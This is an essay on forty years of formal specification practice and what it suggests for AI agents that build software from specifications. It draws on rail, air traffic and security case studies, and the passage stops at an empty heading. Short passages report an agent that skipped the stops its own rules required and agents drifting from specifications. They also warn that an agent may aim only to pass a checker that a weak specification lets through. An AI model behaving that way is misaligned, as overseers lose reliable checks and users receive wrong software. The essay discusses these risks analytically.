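# What decades of formal specification practice predict about spec-driven AI development

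## What a formal specification is, and what changes when AI builds from it

Formal methods are techniques for stating in mathematical language what a computer system must do, and for proving that the system does it. Engineers have used them in industry since the 1980s, mostly where a fault could kill people or cost a lot of money, as in train control, aircraft, operating systems and cryptography. They are attracting new interest because AI coding agents, which are language models that plan, write, run and correct software with little help, now produce code faster than people can read it. One response is to have people state precisely what they want, have the AI build it, and have a machine check the result against that statement. This might remove the risk that the AI does the wrong thing, or it might only move the risk to the statement, which could itself be wrong. About forty years of industrial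 practice provide evidence about which is more likely.

A formal specification states, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what a system must do. The word "specification" on its own is used much more loosely. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports that at a 2025 seminar some researchers reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others thought almost any software artefact could count, including the code.

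A precondition is what must hold before a function runs. For a function that moves money between two bank accounts, it might be that the paying account holds at least the amount being transferred. A postcondition is what the function must then guarantee, in this case that the paying account's balance has fallen by that amount and the other account's has risen by it. An invariant is a property that must hold in every state the system can reach, such as no balance ever being negative. Code has functional correctness if it meets its full behavioural specification for every input. A partial specification covers only some properties or some components. For example, proving that no transfer creates or destroys money doesn't rule out sending the money to the wrong person.

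Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification matches what people want. If a bank wants to allow overdrafts but its specification forbids them, code that refuses them all can pass verification. Only validation can catch specification errors, which are wrong, missing or overly weak requirements, or false assumptions about the environment.

Tests try some inputs, whereas formal verification aims at all of them. There are several ways to go about it:

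- Refinement is a proof that a more abstract description allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. The abstract transfer happens in a single step. The detailed one needs two database writes and a recovery log, and the proof shows that a crash between the writes cannot end in a result the single step would have ruled out.
- Model checking is an automatic search through the states of a model for one that breaks a stated property. With two transfers running at once, a model checker tries the orders in which their steps can interleave and reports any order that overdraws the account.
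- A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof. A person or an AI supplies the argument that the bank's total never changes, and the assistant rejects it if one step fails to follow.

Every such proof has a trusted computing base, which is everything the proof relies on but does not verify: the specification, the tools, the hardware model and any unverified code. For the transfer function, this would probably include the compiler and the assumption that the disk stores what the program writes to it.

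### A sorting routine

Suppose a developer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers and gives as its postcondition that the output is in order. If *out* is the output and *n* its length, the requirement is:

*out*[*i*] ≤ *out*[*i* + 1] for every *i* with 0 ≤ *i* < *n* − 1

Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on ways of pinning down what a developer wants, contains a test of this form, meant to run on thousands of random lists. A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes vacuously, because an empty list has no neighbouring pairs to compare. A routine that always returns 1, 2, 3 also passes, this time after real comparisons. The postcondition is a weak specification, meaning that some wrong program also satisfies it. More rigorous checking would not help, because someone could write a sound proof in Lean that the empty-list routine meets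 the postcondition for every possible input.

The fix is to also require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with every value occurring exactly as often in both. Returning an empty list then fails unless the input is empty, and a routine that drops duplicates fails too. For whole numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one output for each input, so the specification completely describes the result.

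The specification still sets no limit on running time or memory. A routine could satisfy both conditions by trying every arrangement of the list until it finds one that is in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so trying them all at a billion a second would take about 77 years. The conditions also don't require the routine to keep equal items in their original order, a property programmers call "stability". This matters when the list holds records rather than bare numbers. A clerk who sorts bookings by surname, then sorts them again by date, expects the surnames to stay in order within each date.

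The specification can also be impossible to meet for some inputs. Floating-point numbers include a "not a number" value that fails every ordering comparison, so a list containing that value and anything else cannot be put in order. The developer has to add a precondition that excludes the value, and then somebody has to make sure the rest of the program satisfies that precondition.

All these gaps are easy to close once someone has noticed them. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) gives a similar example. A program must factor a number C, and its specification requires A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which provably meets the specification. If the specification's writer then excludes 1, the next version may return −1 and −14.

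### Smith's argument: the model and the world

Smith's paper addressed a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war, when the US Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on program verification. It opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The officers who assessed the warning doubted it because the system was new, tensions were fairly low, and Khrushchev was in New York. The alarm was caused by radar signals reflecting off the moon, which had risen.

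Smith thought that a proof of correctness would not have helped. Designers of a computer system begin with a model, a limited way of conceiving the part of the world that concerns them. A model for drug dosage includes the patient's weight but leaves out most other facts about the patient, because nobody could use a model that included everything. The designers then write both the specification and the program in terms of the model. A proof shows that these two descriptions agree, so that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". But the finished system acts on real patients and real radar echoes, and the proof does not cover how the model relates to them. If someone had written a formal specification for the 1960 system and proved the program against it, there is no reason to think that anyone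 would have considered the moon. Simulation has the same limit because it also relies on the model.

Smith's estimate that verification could handle programs of a few hundred lines is out of date. Imperial College London counts several projects using Lean-based verification that run to tens of thousands of lines. But the paper's argument about models does not depend on program size, and it remains largely unanswered. Forty years later, Chechik and colleagues still write that little is understood about what makes a specification correct or how to validate one.

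Smith's argument shows that a proof cannot guarantee good behaviour in the world. It does not show how often systems fail because the model was wrong rather than the code, and Smith offers only a few anecdotes on that question. Smith also concedes two points relevant to the industrial record. Trying to prove a program correct forces people to make their model explicit, which exposes many bugs. Some domains are also far easier to model than others, as warehouse stock is compared with a negotiation. A sorting routine is an extreme case, since lists and orderings are already mathematical objects. Formal specification probably works best in domains closest to mathematics.

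### Building from specifications in 2026

Spec-driven development means writing a specification first and having an AI agent produce the code from it. In late 2026, most spec-driven development uses specifications in plain language. GitHub's open-source toolkit, Spec Kit, has commands that expand a short request into a specification, draft a technical plan and split the plan into tasks, which an agent then implements one at a time. According to *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a person reviews each Spec Kit document before the next stage begins. Amazon's Kiro needs requirements, a design and a task list before it generates code. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes three levels of commitment to the specification: spec-first teams use it for the task at hand, spec-anchored teams keep it for later maintenance, and spec-as-source teams edit only the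 specification, never the code.

The practice has spread fast. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories, and developers had committed 99.7% of them in 2025 or later. The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners, whose habits differed considerably from what the tool makers prescribe. Agents drafted most of the specifications. Most users of the tools read the drafts only in part or had another agent read them, and nearly everyone checked the code mainly through tests that agents had written. Specification and code diverged in two ways. The agent drifts when it builds something other than what was specified, such as a session that expires after 60 minutes when the specification sets 30. The specification decays if the intended expiry later changes to 60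 minutes and nobody updates the file.

None of these files is a formal specification, and the difference shows in how their rules are enforced. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) traced nine features through a workflow in which almost every control was an instruction to the same model it constrained. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent compared the project's files with the list of permitted changes and was supposed to stop if it found any other change. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped in four. Most of the changes came from the authors' own requests or from the computing environment, so the lapses were mild. But the same agent ran the check, judged the result and decided whether the rule applied.

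Other kinds of specification leave less to the agent's judgment than prose does. Random tests like the one for sorting are stricter than prose, and richer type systems are stricter still. With them, a compiler can reject any matrix multiplication whose dimensions don't fit. Machine-checked contracts are the strictest. They state preconditions and postconditions, and a verifier accepts the code only with a proof covering every input.

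### What people have measured

There is little evidence on whether spec-driven development reduces defects. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, knew of no peer-reviewed study that had measured its effects as a team practice. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), a comparison of six frameworks, concludes that the effects of OpenSpec, a popular lightweight tool, on quality, time and cost still need to be measured. Piskala mentions error reductions of up to 50%, but the figure is secondhand.

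*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging figures. The study scored the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 open-source repositories against an international standard for requirements. Bug fixes made up 20.4% of all commits in the lowest-scoring third of the repositories but only 11.8% in the top third, though the results for bug density were mixed. The top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third. Well-run projects may both write better specifications and have fewer bugs. Every repository in the sample used specifications, so the study only compares good specifications with poor ones.

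InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) reports a small controlled study with a contrary result. Five experienced reviewers each examined two AI-generated banking services, using an approved specification for one and only the list of functions for the other. They found 52.5% of the known departures from the intended design with the specification and 51.8% without it, and the specification raised the average review time from 27 minutes to 48. With the specification, they could tie 81% of their findings to a particular requirement. Without it, the figure was zero because they had no requirements to cite.

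In the same article, strong models succeeded on simple tasks 59% of the time when asked for code directly, 92% when they wrote their own specification first, and 95% when they reasoned about edge cases first but wrote no specification. Most of the gain on easy work therefore seems to come from thinking before coding. On the full banking service, a weaker model improved from 23.8% to 45% when it wrote a specification and then built from it in a separate step, but the sample was four and the extra step also gave the model a second pass at the problem.

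Some evidence supports specifications that a machine can run. On FeatureBench, a set of 200 tasks that add features to software, *CodeSpec* (2026) reports a pass rate of 49.9% for agents working from executable specifications, compared with 41.1% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the same underlying model. However, the average cost rose from 10 cents to 16, and the number of tasks fully resolved rose only from 23 to 28. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added automatic checks against the existing code to a specification workflow and gained 0.15 points on a five-point quality scale, which is evidence for the checks more than for the specifications.

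The reports conflict on whether specifications reduce effort. One team that Agarwal and colleagues quote used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, took about twice as long, and could not prove that the code was any better. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) finds tasks on which careful specification cuts token use substantially. These findings can both be true, because writing a specification uses tokens and saves them only if the agent would otherwise have strayed from the task. Most of the practitioners in the interviews found agents more reliable with specifications, but they could not separate that effect from improvements in the models over the same months. These studies do not follow comparable teams for long enough to count the defects that reach users. They also examine prose specifications and tests, so we cannot infer from them what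 requiring proofs would do.

### The argument under test

The case for machine-checked specifications does not come from studies of this kind. It is a short deductive argument:

1. The checker accepts a program only if the program meets the specification.
2. Nobody runs a program that the checker has not accepted.
3. So every program that runs meets the specification, whoever or whatever wrote it.

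If the premises hold, people don't need to trust the AI that writes the program, because the checker will reject any program that breaks the specification, even if the AI is unreliable or adversarial. Errors can still come from the specification or from anything else the proof relies on, such as the checker, the compiler, the hardware model and the surrounding unverified code. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI extend this reasoning from programs to AI systems that act in the world. Tools that work from plain-language specifications never satisfy the first premise, because prose has no exact meaning for a checker to enforce.

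An obvious reply is that the difficulty has only moved from writing the code to writing the specification. According to Imperial College London, a flawless specification for a messy real-world application may be longer and harder to write than the application itself. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly adds that when code faithfully implements a flawed specification, the failure is harder to diagnose because the code looks coherent and passes its checks.

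One of Smith's examples fits the new situation better than the old one. You order a refrigerator from an independent supplier and try to write a contract so precise that you would be happy with anything that met it. You ask for an inside temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, at most 200 watts, half a cubic metre of space and a cost under $100. The contract doesn't exclude a cold plastic bag, a machine that weighs more than a ton, or one that flings projectiles when the door opens. Contracts between people work because both sides fill such gaps with common sense. Human programmers do the same, and hardly any would return an empty list when asked for a sorted one. Language models now supply much of this common sense too, which is presumably why plain-language files work at all. But relying on it means trusting the builder, which the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

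An agent that keeps revising a program until the checker accepts it can stop at any program that meets the specification, and a weak specification allows wrong ones. In most past industrial projects, the programmers knew what the system was for, so the record of those projects may understate the harm a weak specification does when the builder lacks that knowledge or does not act on it.

Deduction alone can't establish how much risk the checker removes and how much remains in the specification, so we ask four questions about each industrial case. How much labour and time did the specification take? Which errors did it remove? Were the remaining errors in unverified code, the tools, the specification, or beliefs about the world? How well did partial specifications work, where a team proved only a property such as "never loses data" and relied on ordinary testing for the rest?

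## Rail, air traffic and security systems built from formal specifications

The software of Paris Metro Line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998, is the nearest industrial precedent for writing a specification and letting something else produce the code. Its developers wrote the safety-critical part in B, a formal method that uses one notation for the specification, the design and the program. A translator then turned the final version into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work. The British firm Praxis built the next three systems discussed here using other notations, and its programmers wrote the code by hand, but it published more about what its specifications cost and which faults they exposed.

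### Paris Metro Line 14 and the B method

A B development begins with an abstract machine, which has some variables, an invariant over them, and operations that change them. Take a machine much simpler than anything in Line 14, which records the block (section of track) each train is in. Write *pos*(*t*) for the block of train *t*. The invariant is that no two trains share a block:

*pos*(*t*) ≠ *pos*(*u*) whenever *t* ≠ *u*

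The machine has one operation, which moves train *t* into block *b*. Its precondition is that *b* is empty, and it sets *pos*(*t*) to *b*.

The B tools then generate proof obligations, which are statements that the developers or an automatic prover must prove. One obligation is that the initial state satisfies the invariant. Each operation adds another, of the form:

*I* ∧ *P* ⇒ [*S*] *I*

Here *I* is the invariant, *P* the precondition and *S* the effect, and [*S*] *I* is the condition that must be true before *S* for *I* to be true afterward. In the train example, the developer must prove that if no two trains share a block and *b* is empty, then no two trains share a block after *t* moves into *b*. An automatic prover can prove this immediately. Without the precondition, the obligation would be false, because *b* might already hold another train, and the failed proof would lead the developer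 to the missing condition.

The developer next refines the abstract machine. A program based directly on that machine would have to look up every train to find out whether *b* is empty, so the developer may instead use an array, *occ*, that holds 1 for each occupied block and 0 for the others. A linking invariant connects the two descriptions: *occ*(*b*) = 1 exactly when some train is in *b*. The refined operation must set the new block's entry to 1 and the old block's entry to 0. If the developer forgets the second step, the linking invariant fails and the refinement cannot be proved. Developers keep refining until only assignments, conditionals and loops remain, and the translator converts the final version to Ada.

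The proofs show that the last version of the model is consistent with the abstract machine. They do not cover the translator or show that the abstract machine specifies the right behavior. The machine above contains a dangerous specification error even though every proof obligation holds. A real train has length, so it occupies two blocks while it crosses from one to the next. The machine frees the old block as soon as the train enters the new one, so a second train could run into the back of the first.

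For Line 14, the developers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, which yielded 86,000 lines of Ada, so the formal model was longer than the program. They found no bugs after completing the proofs, either in functional validation or later. The functional validation result is the important one because no proof could compare the B model with the plain-language requirements. People had to make that comparison by reading both and testing the finished software. If the tests were good, the model was faithful to the requirements, at least in the situations the tests covered. This account calls for some caution because it is the B industry's own description of its best-known success.

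*Using B as a High Level Programming Language* (2021) gives detailed proof statistics for a later project, the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport near Paris. The shuttle's 158,000 lines of Ada came with 43,600 proof obligations. The automatic prover settled 92% of them, and proofs that the engineers had written for reuse settled about 5% more. People proved the remaining 1,400 or so one at a time. They wrote just over a third of the B model, and a rule-based refinement tool produced the other 118,000 lines. People now propose a similar division of work for AI agents, with a language model in place of the rule-based tool.

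By then, most of the human work had moved to the specification. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, breaks down the labour on New York's Canarsie subway line. The line's onboard safety software alone was larger than all of Line 14's safety software. Formalising the software requirements took 28 person-months, while refinement to Ada, interactive proof and functional testing took 9 each. If an AI agent had done all the refinement and proof without human help, the project would have saved 18 of its 55 person-months.

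Proved rail software also depends on facts about the railway. If the track layout data are wrong, software that meets its specification can still protect the wrong stretch of track. Siemens proved the control software for the San Juan metro in B, but the proofs assumed certain properties of the track layout, which engineers had to check separately against the real network. The usual B prover ran out of memory on about 80 of these properties. In *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues describe using ProB instead.

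### CDIS: a formal specification without proofs

CDIS, an information display system for British air traffic controllers, was built from a precise specification with hardly any proof. According to Anthony Hall, who worked on it at Praxis, it ran about 200,000 lines of code on nearly 100 computers and went into operation in 1993. Praxis specified its functions in a variant of VDM, an older formal notation, and programmers developed the code from the specification in informal steps. *Redevelopment of an Industrial Case Study Using Event B and Rodin*, which describes a later rebuild of part of the specification with newer tools, reports that the original project produced about 1,200 pages of specification and 3,000 pages of design, and that nobody had applied formal reasoning to the specification.

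In the first 16 months after delivery, users and engineers found roughly 150 defects, or about 0.75 per thousand lines of code. Hall calls this far better than the industry norm of the time. By other accounts, the defect rate was close to a tenth of that for comparable air traffic systems, and productivity was at least as good.

It is hard to say how much of this the formal specification explains. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, analysed the project independently and did not credit formal specification alone. They note that people tend to think about evaluating a technology only after they have used it, when careful measurement has become difficult. No similar team built the same system from an ordinary specification, so CDIS has no direct comparison. Comparing parts of the system with each other doesn't fully solve this, because Praxis chose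 its notations to suit the parts. It used VDM for the main functions and a notation for communicating processes for the network, so any difference in faults could come from the notation or from the difficulty of the part.

The engineers on Praxis's next large formal project cited the analysis as evidence that a formal specification leads to simpler code that is easier to understand. *Comments on Formal Methods Application*, a commentary on an experiment with students, calls the analysis's results inconclusive. These views could both be right, because a specification may plausibly reduce faults by making code simpler even if nobody can separate its effect from that of good engineers and thorough testing.

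### SHOLIS: which activities found the faults

The activities were measured separately in that next project, SHOLIS. The system warns crews of British naval ships when conditions exceed the safe limits for a helicopter to take off or land. Praxis turned more than 4,000 requirements in English into a specification of about 300 pages, mostly in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. Its programmers wrote the code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada with annotations that tools can check. King, Hammond and colleagues (2000), in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, report 19 person-years of work and 330 faults. They counted only errors in the specification, design or code that could have reached the delivered system.

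An earlier version of the study, *The Value of Verification*, used a slightly broader definition of a fault and gives this breakdown:

| Activity | Share of faults found | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | 3.5% | 5% |
| Proofs about the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% |
| High-level design | 1.5% | 2% |
| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 26.5% | 17.5% |
| Unit tests | 16% | 25% |
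| Integration tests | 1% | 1% |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Other, including management | 8% | 32% |

The proofs about the specification took less than six person-months and found as many faults as unit testing, which took ten times the effort. Part of the advantage comes from timing, since earlier checks find the easy faults. But two teams had already formally reviewed the specification before the proofs began. While the provers worked, an independent team spent a similar amount of effort analysing the same specification to write about 300 pages of test cases. The provers found 50 faults in the specification, compared with four found by the test writers.

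Most of these proofs concerned preconditions. For each operation, an engineer had to show that it had a legal result whenever its stated precondition held. An operation that raises a value fails this test if its precondition allows the value to be at its upper limit already. King and colleagues sort 32 of the faults into types. Eleven were contradictions within the specification, such as an operation whose required result broke an invariant. Seven were missing cases, and in four the model left out necessary history, such as whether the user had made the selection required before a page becomes available.

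The other ten faults matter more for the question of AI. In six, the specification was consistent but described the wrong behaviour. In four, it did not specify what should happen to some variable, so an implementation could have changed that variable arbitrarily. The preconditions came out as expected in these cases. The engineers noticed the faults because they had to understand the specification closely to write the proofs, and it did not match what they knew the system should do. An AI writing the proofs would probably have exposed the contradictions and missing cases too, but it could have completed the proofs for these ten without anyone studying the operations closely enough to see that they were wrong. An AI could also compare the specification with the English requirements, but that is a separate task from proving, and a checker cannot confirm that the comparison was done well.

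Many specification errors remained even after this. About a fifth of all faults were found during system validation, by running the finished system, and these often came from the requirements themselves or from mistakes in translating them into Z. Validation tests were also the second most efficient way of finding faults, well ahead of unit tests.

Proofs about the code mostly exposed rare run-time errors such as overflows. They also revealed one significant bug, a path through the program that broke an invariant. A developer who knew about it could put the test installation into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons. Unit tests found errors in two critical calculations that the proofs could not have caught, because SPARK's proof model could not handle rounding precisely. King and colleagues sampled other unit-test faults and concluded that code proof would have found them if it had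 come first. The low share for code proof in the table is therefore partly due to the amount of testing already done.

The team did not try to specify the whole system in full. One procedure in the middle of the system had a postcondition 315 lines long, and a complete one for the scheduler above it would have been at least ten times longer, so at that level the engineers proved only selected properties, such as the safety invariants. The device drivers at the bottom had no formal specification, so the proofs just named the functions they relied on. The engineers also switched off the compiler's optimiser after finding a bug in it.

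King and colleagues had not analysed how serious the faults were, and they published before the navy had finished evaluating the system, so they have no record of faults in service. Still, the comparison of 50 faults with four is among the best evidence that formal work on a specification finds errors early. The SHOLIS figures are consistent with Hall's more general argument, in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, that formal methods are most effective in requirements, specification and high-level design.

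### Tokeneer: what a public release exposed

The US National Security Agency commissioned Tokeneer to find out whether Praxis could meet a demanding security standard at a reasonable cost. The system controls the door to a room of secure workstations. A visitor presents a smartcard and a fingerprint, and if both pass, the software unlocks the door and writes onto the card what the visitor may do inside.

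Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006) report in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* that three people working part-time spent 260 person-days on Tokeneer and produced 9,939 lines of core code. That is 38 lines a day overall, or 203 during coding. Spinellis (2008) says in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* that long runs of repetitive code inflate the overall figure. Requirements and specification took 22% of the effort, and coding and proving the core took 29%. System testing took 4%, against about 25% on a typical Praxis project, but the 4% excludes the work of an independent firm that built the test environment and ran its own tests.

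The independent firm simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks. It found two failures within the project's scope, both omissions from the user manual, so Barnes and colleagues could report zero defects in the core software. In 2008 the agency released the code, specifications, proofs and tests to the public. AdaCore's *Tokeneer*, a summary by a company that sells Ada tools, lists four defects since delivery. Barnes (2011), in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*, counts five:

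- The program multiplied a duration from a configuration file by ten before checking its size. A large enough number could crash the program, possibly with the door open. A fresh analysis just before the release revealed this. The original proofs had left out overflow checks because the tools of the time handled them poorly.
- A successful deletion of a log file could erase the record of an earlier audit failure, because a programmer had written "and" for "or". Spinellis found this after less than an hour of reading.
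- A procedure tested the wrong variable, probably through a copying mistake. An automatic analyser found it.
- A function ignored its argument and read a global variable instead. The two always had the same value in the existing program, so the mistake did no harm. The programmers had hidden this code from the SPARK tools because it used a feature the tools did not allow.
- One branch of the code could never run.

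Barnes considers two of these harmless and three potential security problems. All five are faults in the code, and the project's proofs missed them because the proofs covered only some properties. The procedure that tested the wrong variable had no stated postcondition, so the tools assumed one that is always true. Every program satisfies such a postcondition, so the proof passed vacuously. Five defects in 9,939 lines is about 0.5 per thousand, not far below the CDIS figure of 0.75. The two numbers measure different things, though, because CDIS's defects appeared in ordinary use, while people searching with better tools found Tokeneer's. A defect count, even a count of zero, therefore depends partly on how hard people have looked.

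Tokeneer also allows a comparison within a single project. The same engineers wrote 3,697 lines of support software for the simulated devices, following good ordinary practice but without a formal specification or SPARK. Barnes reports that when outsiders reviewed the whole program, the most significant errors were in the support software. The comparison is imperfect because the two parts did different jobs, but differences in programmer skill cannot explain the result.

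Other testers checked whether the specification itself was right. They wrote a second model directly from the requirements and used it to generate tests in which one precondition at a time was false. They found nine odd behaviours. In one, the door stays unlocked for a set period after an employee enters. During that period a second employee presents a card, which the system rejects without locking the door. The second employee doesn't notice the message on the screen and walks in. In another, a security officer loads new settings from a faulty disk, and the system falls back on default settings with a later closing time. The officer sees one value that happens to match the new file and assumes the update worked.

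None of the security properties that Praxis formalised required the person who passed the checks to be the person who walked through the door. The testers thought it very unlikely that someone else would enter by accident, and they still judged Tokeneer secure for its purpose because the requirements assumed that everyone nearby had clearance and meant no harm.

### How far the results carry over to AI agents

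Most of the engineers who wrote about SHOLIS and Tokeneer worked for Praxis, and firms rarely publish their failures. The SHOLIS proofs also took an unusual team of experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had used formal methods for years. Barnes and colleagues leave open whether anyone but Praxis's own professionals could follow the approach. AI may now supply much of the skill that proofs used to require, so the need for such expertise is a weaker objection to building software this way.

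It does less for the customer, who has to judge whether the specification is right. At the National Security Agency, someone fluent in Z reviewed the Tokeneer specification with people who knew the problem. Barnes and colleagues say that others could learn to read Z adequately in a few days, given good English text alongside it. Barnes is less optimistic about customers in general, and writes that agreeing a formal specification with the customer and delivering exactly that is attractive but works only when the customer truly engages with the notation. A more realistic aim is to keep the specification inside the development team and use it to find precise questions, which the team then asks in the customer's own language. The same could work with an AI agent, if somebody asks the questions and answers them carefully.

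The problems were also well suited to the method. SHOLIS was a single process on a single processor, apart from a backup, and King and colleagues doubt that they could have achieved as much on a heavily distributed system. The Tokeneer team decided on the first day which parts belonged to the system. CDIS was large and distributed, but nobody proved it correct. These projects therefore give good reason to expect that formalising requirements will expose faults in systems of limited scope, whoever writes the code. The evidence is much weaker for a sprawling business application whose owners disagree about what it should do.

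The programmers' behaviour is harder to allow for. Much of Tokeneer's code had to satisfy only weak specifications, but nearly all of it was correct because the engineers had read the full specification, understood what the door was for, and were trying to make it work. The low defect counts from these projects are therefore weak evidence of what an AI agent would deliver if it worked only to pass the checker.

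## Why most software firms did not adopt formal specification

Few projects followed the example of Line 14, SHOLIS and Tokeneer. Even in high-assurance fields such as medical devices and aircraft, most people do not use formal methods, according to *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, an essay by the formal specification specialist Hillel Wayne. The reason matters for software that AI builds. AI could remove the obstacle by writing the proofs if firms stayed away because proofs cost too much, but AI-written proofs would help much less if the obstacle was that nobody could state exactly what the software should do.

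### Surveys of users and experts

Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, studied twelve projects on behalf of American and Canadian government agencies. The projects included the shutdown system of a Canadian nuclear plant, a railway signalling system and software for oscilloscopes. The conclusions were encouraging, but the choice of cases favoured success. For example, the researchers picked one Praxis project partly because it had finished and its engineers had recorded data. That project had few faults, but nobody could tell whether this was due to the formal specification, object-oriented programming or talented staff.

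A larger survey followed in 2009. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, in *Formal Methods*, gathered data on 62 industrial projects, in 56 cases from people who had worked on them. The respondents reported these effects:

| Effect on | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

Respondents called the use of formal methods a success in 95% of the projects, and none ruled out using similar methods again. But the researchers had found the projects through publications, mailing lists and personal contacts, and they warn that people who saw no value in formal methods were probably under-represented. This kind of bias can be large. Suppose formal methods improved quality in only half the projects that tried them, but successful teams were ten times as likely to answer. Ten of every eleven answers, or 91%,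 would then report an improvement. The true share may be much higher than half, but the survey cannot show this. In a companion paper, *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues stress that theirs was not a statistical survey and supports no general inferences.

Most respondents reported no effect on time or cost, or had no data, so even satisfied users often had no measured savings to show a sceptical manager.

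Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol invited 170 specialists to take part in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (2020), and 130 replied. About 64% called the impact on industrial software development a partial success, 3% called it a success, and nearly a third called it a failure or partial failure. Most thought formal methods repay their costs, but only 15% thought they do so immediately.

The same experts chose from 17 possible reasons for slow adoption, and could add others. The most common choice was engineers' lack of training (71.5%), followed by the limitations of academic tools and poor integration with the way industry designs systems (66.9% each). Only 26.9% chose "too costly, with no perceived immediate added value", and 13.1% thought that other approaches to software quality work better. These experts have built careers on formal methods, so they may be quicker to blame a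 lack of training than a lack of benefit. The list also had no option for firms that cannot say precisely what their software should do, so the survey did not measure how common that problem is.

*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) surveyed a wider group, though still mostly through channels for experts. It received 216 responses between August 2017 and March 2019, a response rate of 1 to 2%. Half the respondents had used formal methods in practice as engineers or consultants. Respondents as a group rated scaling to large systems as the toughest challenge, followed by skills and education, and generally seemed to find the methods useful but hard to use. The results closely match those of a questionnaire from around 1992, so the obstacles seem to have changed little in 25 years.

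People with more experience of a method were also more likely to plan to use it again. Its value may become clear with practice, or people who disliked it may have stopped before gaining much experience. Respondents who planned to reduce their use of formal methods, who are probably the closest in these surveys to the firms that gave up, ranked weak tools and the difficulty of relating proofs to real systems as bigger obstacles than a lack of skills.

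The published evidence also somewhat understates adoption. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, a paper from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, points out that successful techniques often acquire new names, such as "model-based development", and that companies have less reason than researchers to publicise them. Many programmers also use type systems, which prove limited properties of every program that compiles. But most firms did not adopt the fuller kind of specification, in which somebody writes down the intended behaviour of a particular system.

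### What stood in the way

Lack of training is the obstacle that experts name most often, but it is partly a consequence of the others, since few firms will train people in a method they don't expect to benefit from. It also limits proof more than specification. Someone who proves code correct needs to know mathematics, computer science, the application, the program and the proof tool, which Wayne describes as a specialty in itself. Writing specifications is less demanding. In a project to verify the built-in instructions of its AAMP5 processor, Rockwell Collins found that its engineers could read and write formal specifications, although an earlier project had failed partly because the specification language seemed too complex.

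Woodcock and colleagues report that proofs in the same project took more than 300 hours per instruction, though this included learning the tool and building basic theories. On the company's next processor, the effort per instruction fell almost tenfold for the 54 of 80 instructions that the team proved correct, but the old proof techniques stopped working when the team reached more complex instructions. Rockwell Collins had planted two subtle errors in the AAMP5 code to test the outside team doing the proofs, and that team found both.

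Few software firms needed the level of assurance that proof provides. Wayne argues that most can settle for code that is 90, 95 or 99% correct, because better testing and careful review achieve this far more cheaply than proof. One such method, Cleanroom, relies on documentation and intensive review, and can bring defects below one per thousand lines without proofs. But firms could also overestimate the cost of proof. In the 1990s, the team behind Mondex, an electronic cash card, wrote its security proofs by hand to control costs. When researchers mechanised the proofs about ten years later, with better tools, the work cost a tenth as much as the original development.

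A specification also needs upkeep, because each change to the software may require changes to the specification and its proofs. But respondents to Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey rated this the least difficult of the listed challenges, although users of theorem provers found it harder than users of more automatic methods. In Garavel and colleagues' survey, 97% of the experts who responded thought that formal methods definitely or probably make long-term maintenance easier. However, people who answer such surveys may tend to work on systems whose purpose changes slowly, such as trains and aircraft. A firm that changes its product every week would probably never have started using formal specification, so the surveys likely understate this obstacle for ordinary software.

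The remaining obstacle is that there is often no agreed statement of what the software should do. Wayne gives the example of a logging system with the requirement "all messages are logged". The requirement doesn't specify whether this includes messages that never reach the system, whether a message may appear twice, or what should happen if the server fails halfway through writing one. Somebody has to choose among several reasonable answers to each of these questions.

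The Mondex team met this problem even with a small, self-contained product. The specifiers had little trouble formalising the card's existing design, but found it harder to write an abstract model that matched the design and also captured what security meant, including that no transaction creates value and that all value is accounted for. One respondent to the 2009 survey likewise blamed a cost increase largely on the lack of precise information about how the software should behave. Once working code had established that behaviour, formal specification and verification were "relatively straightforward".

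### Intel and the Pentium bug

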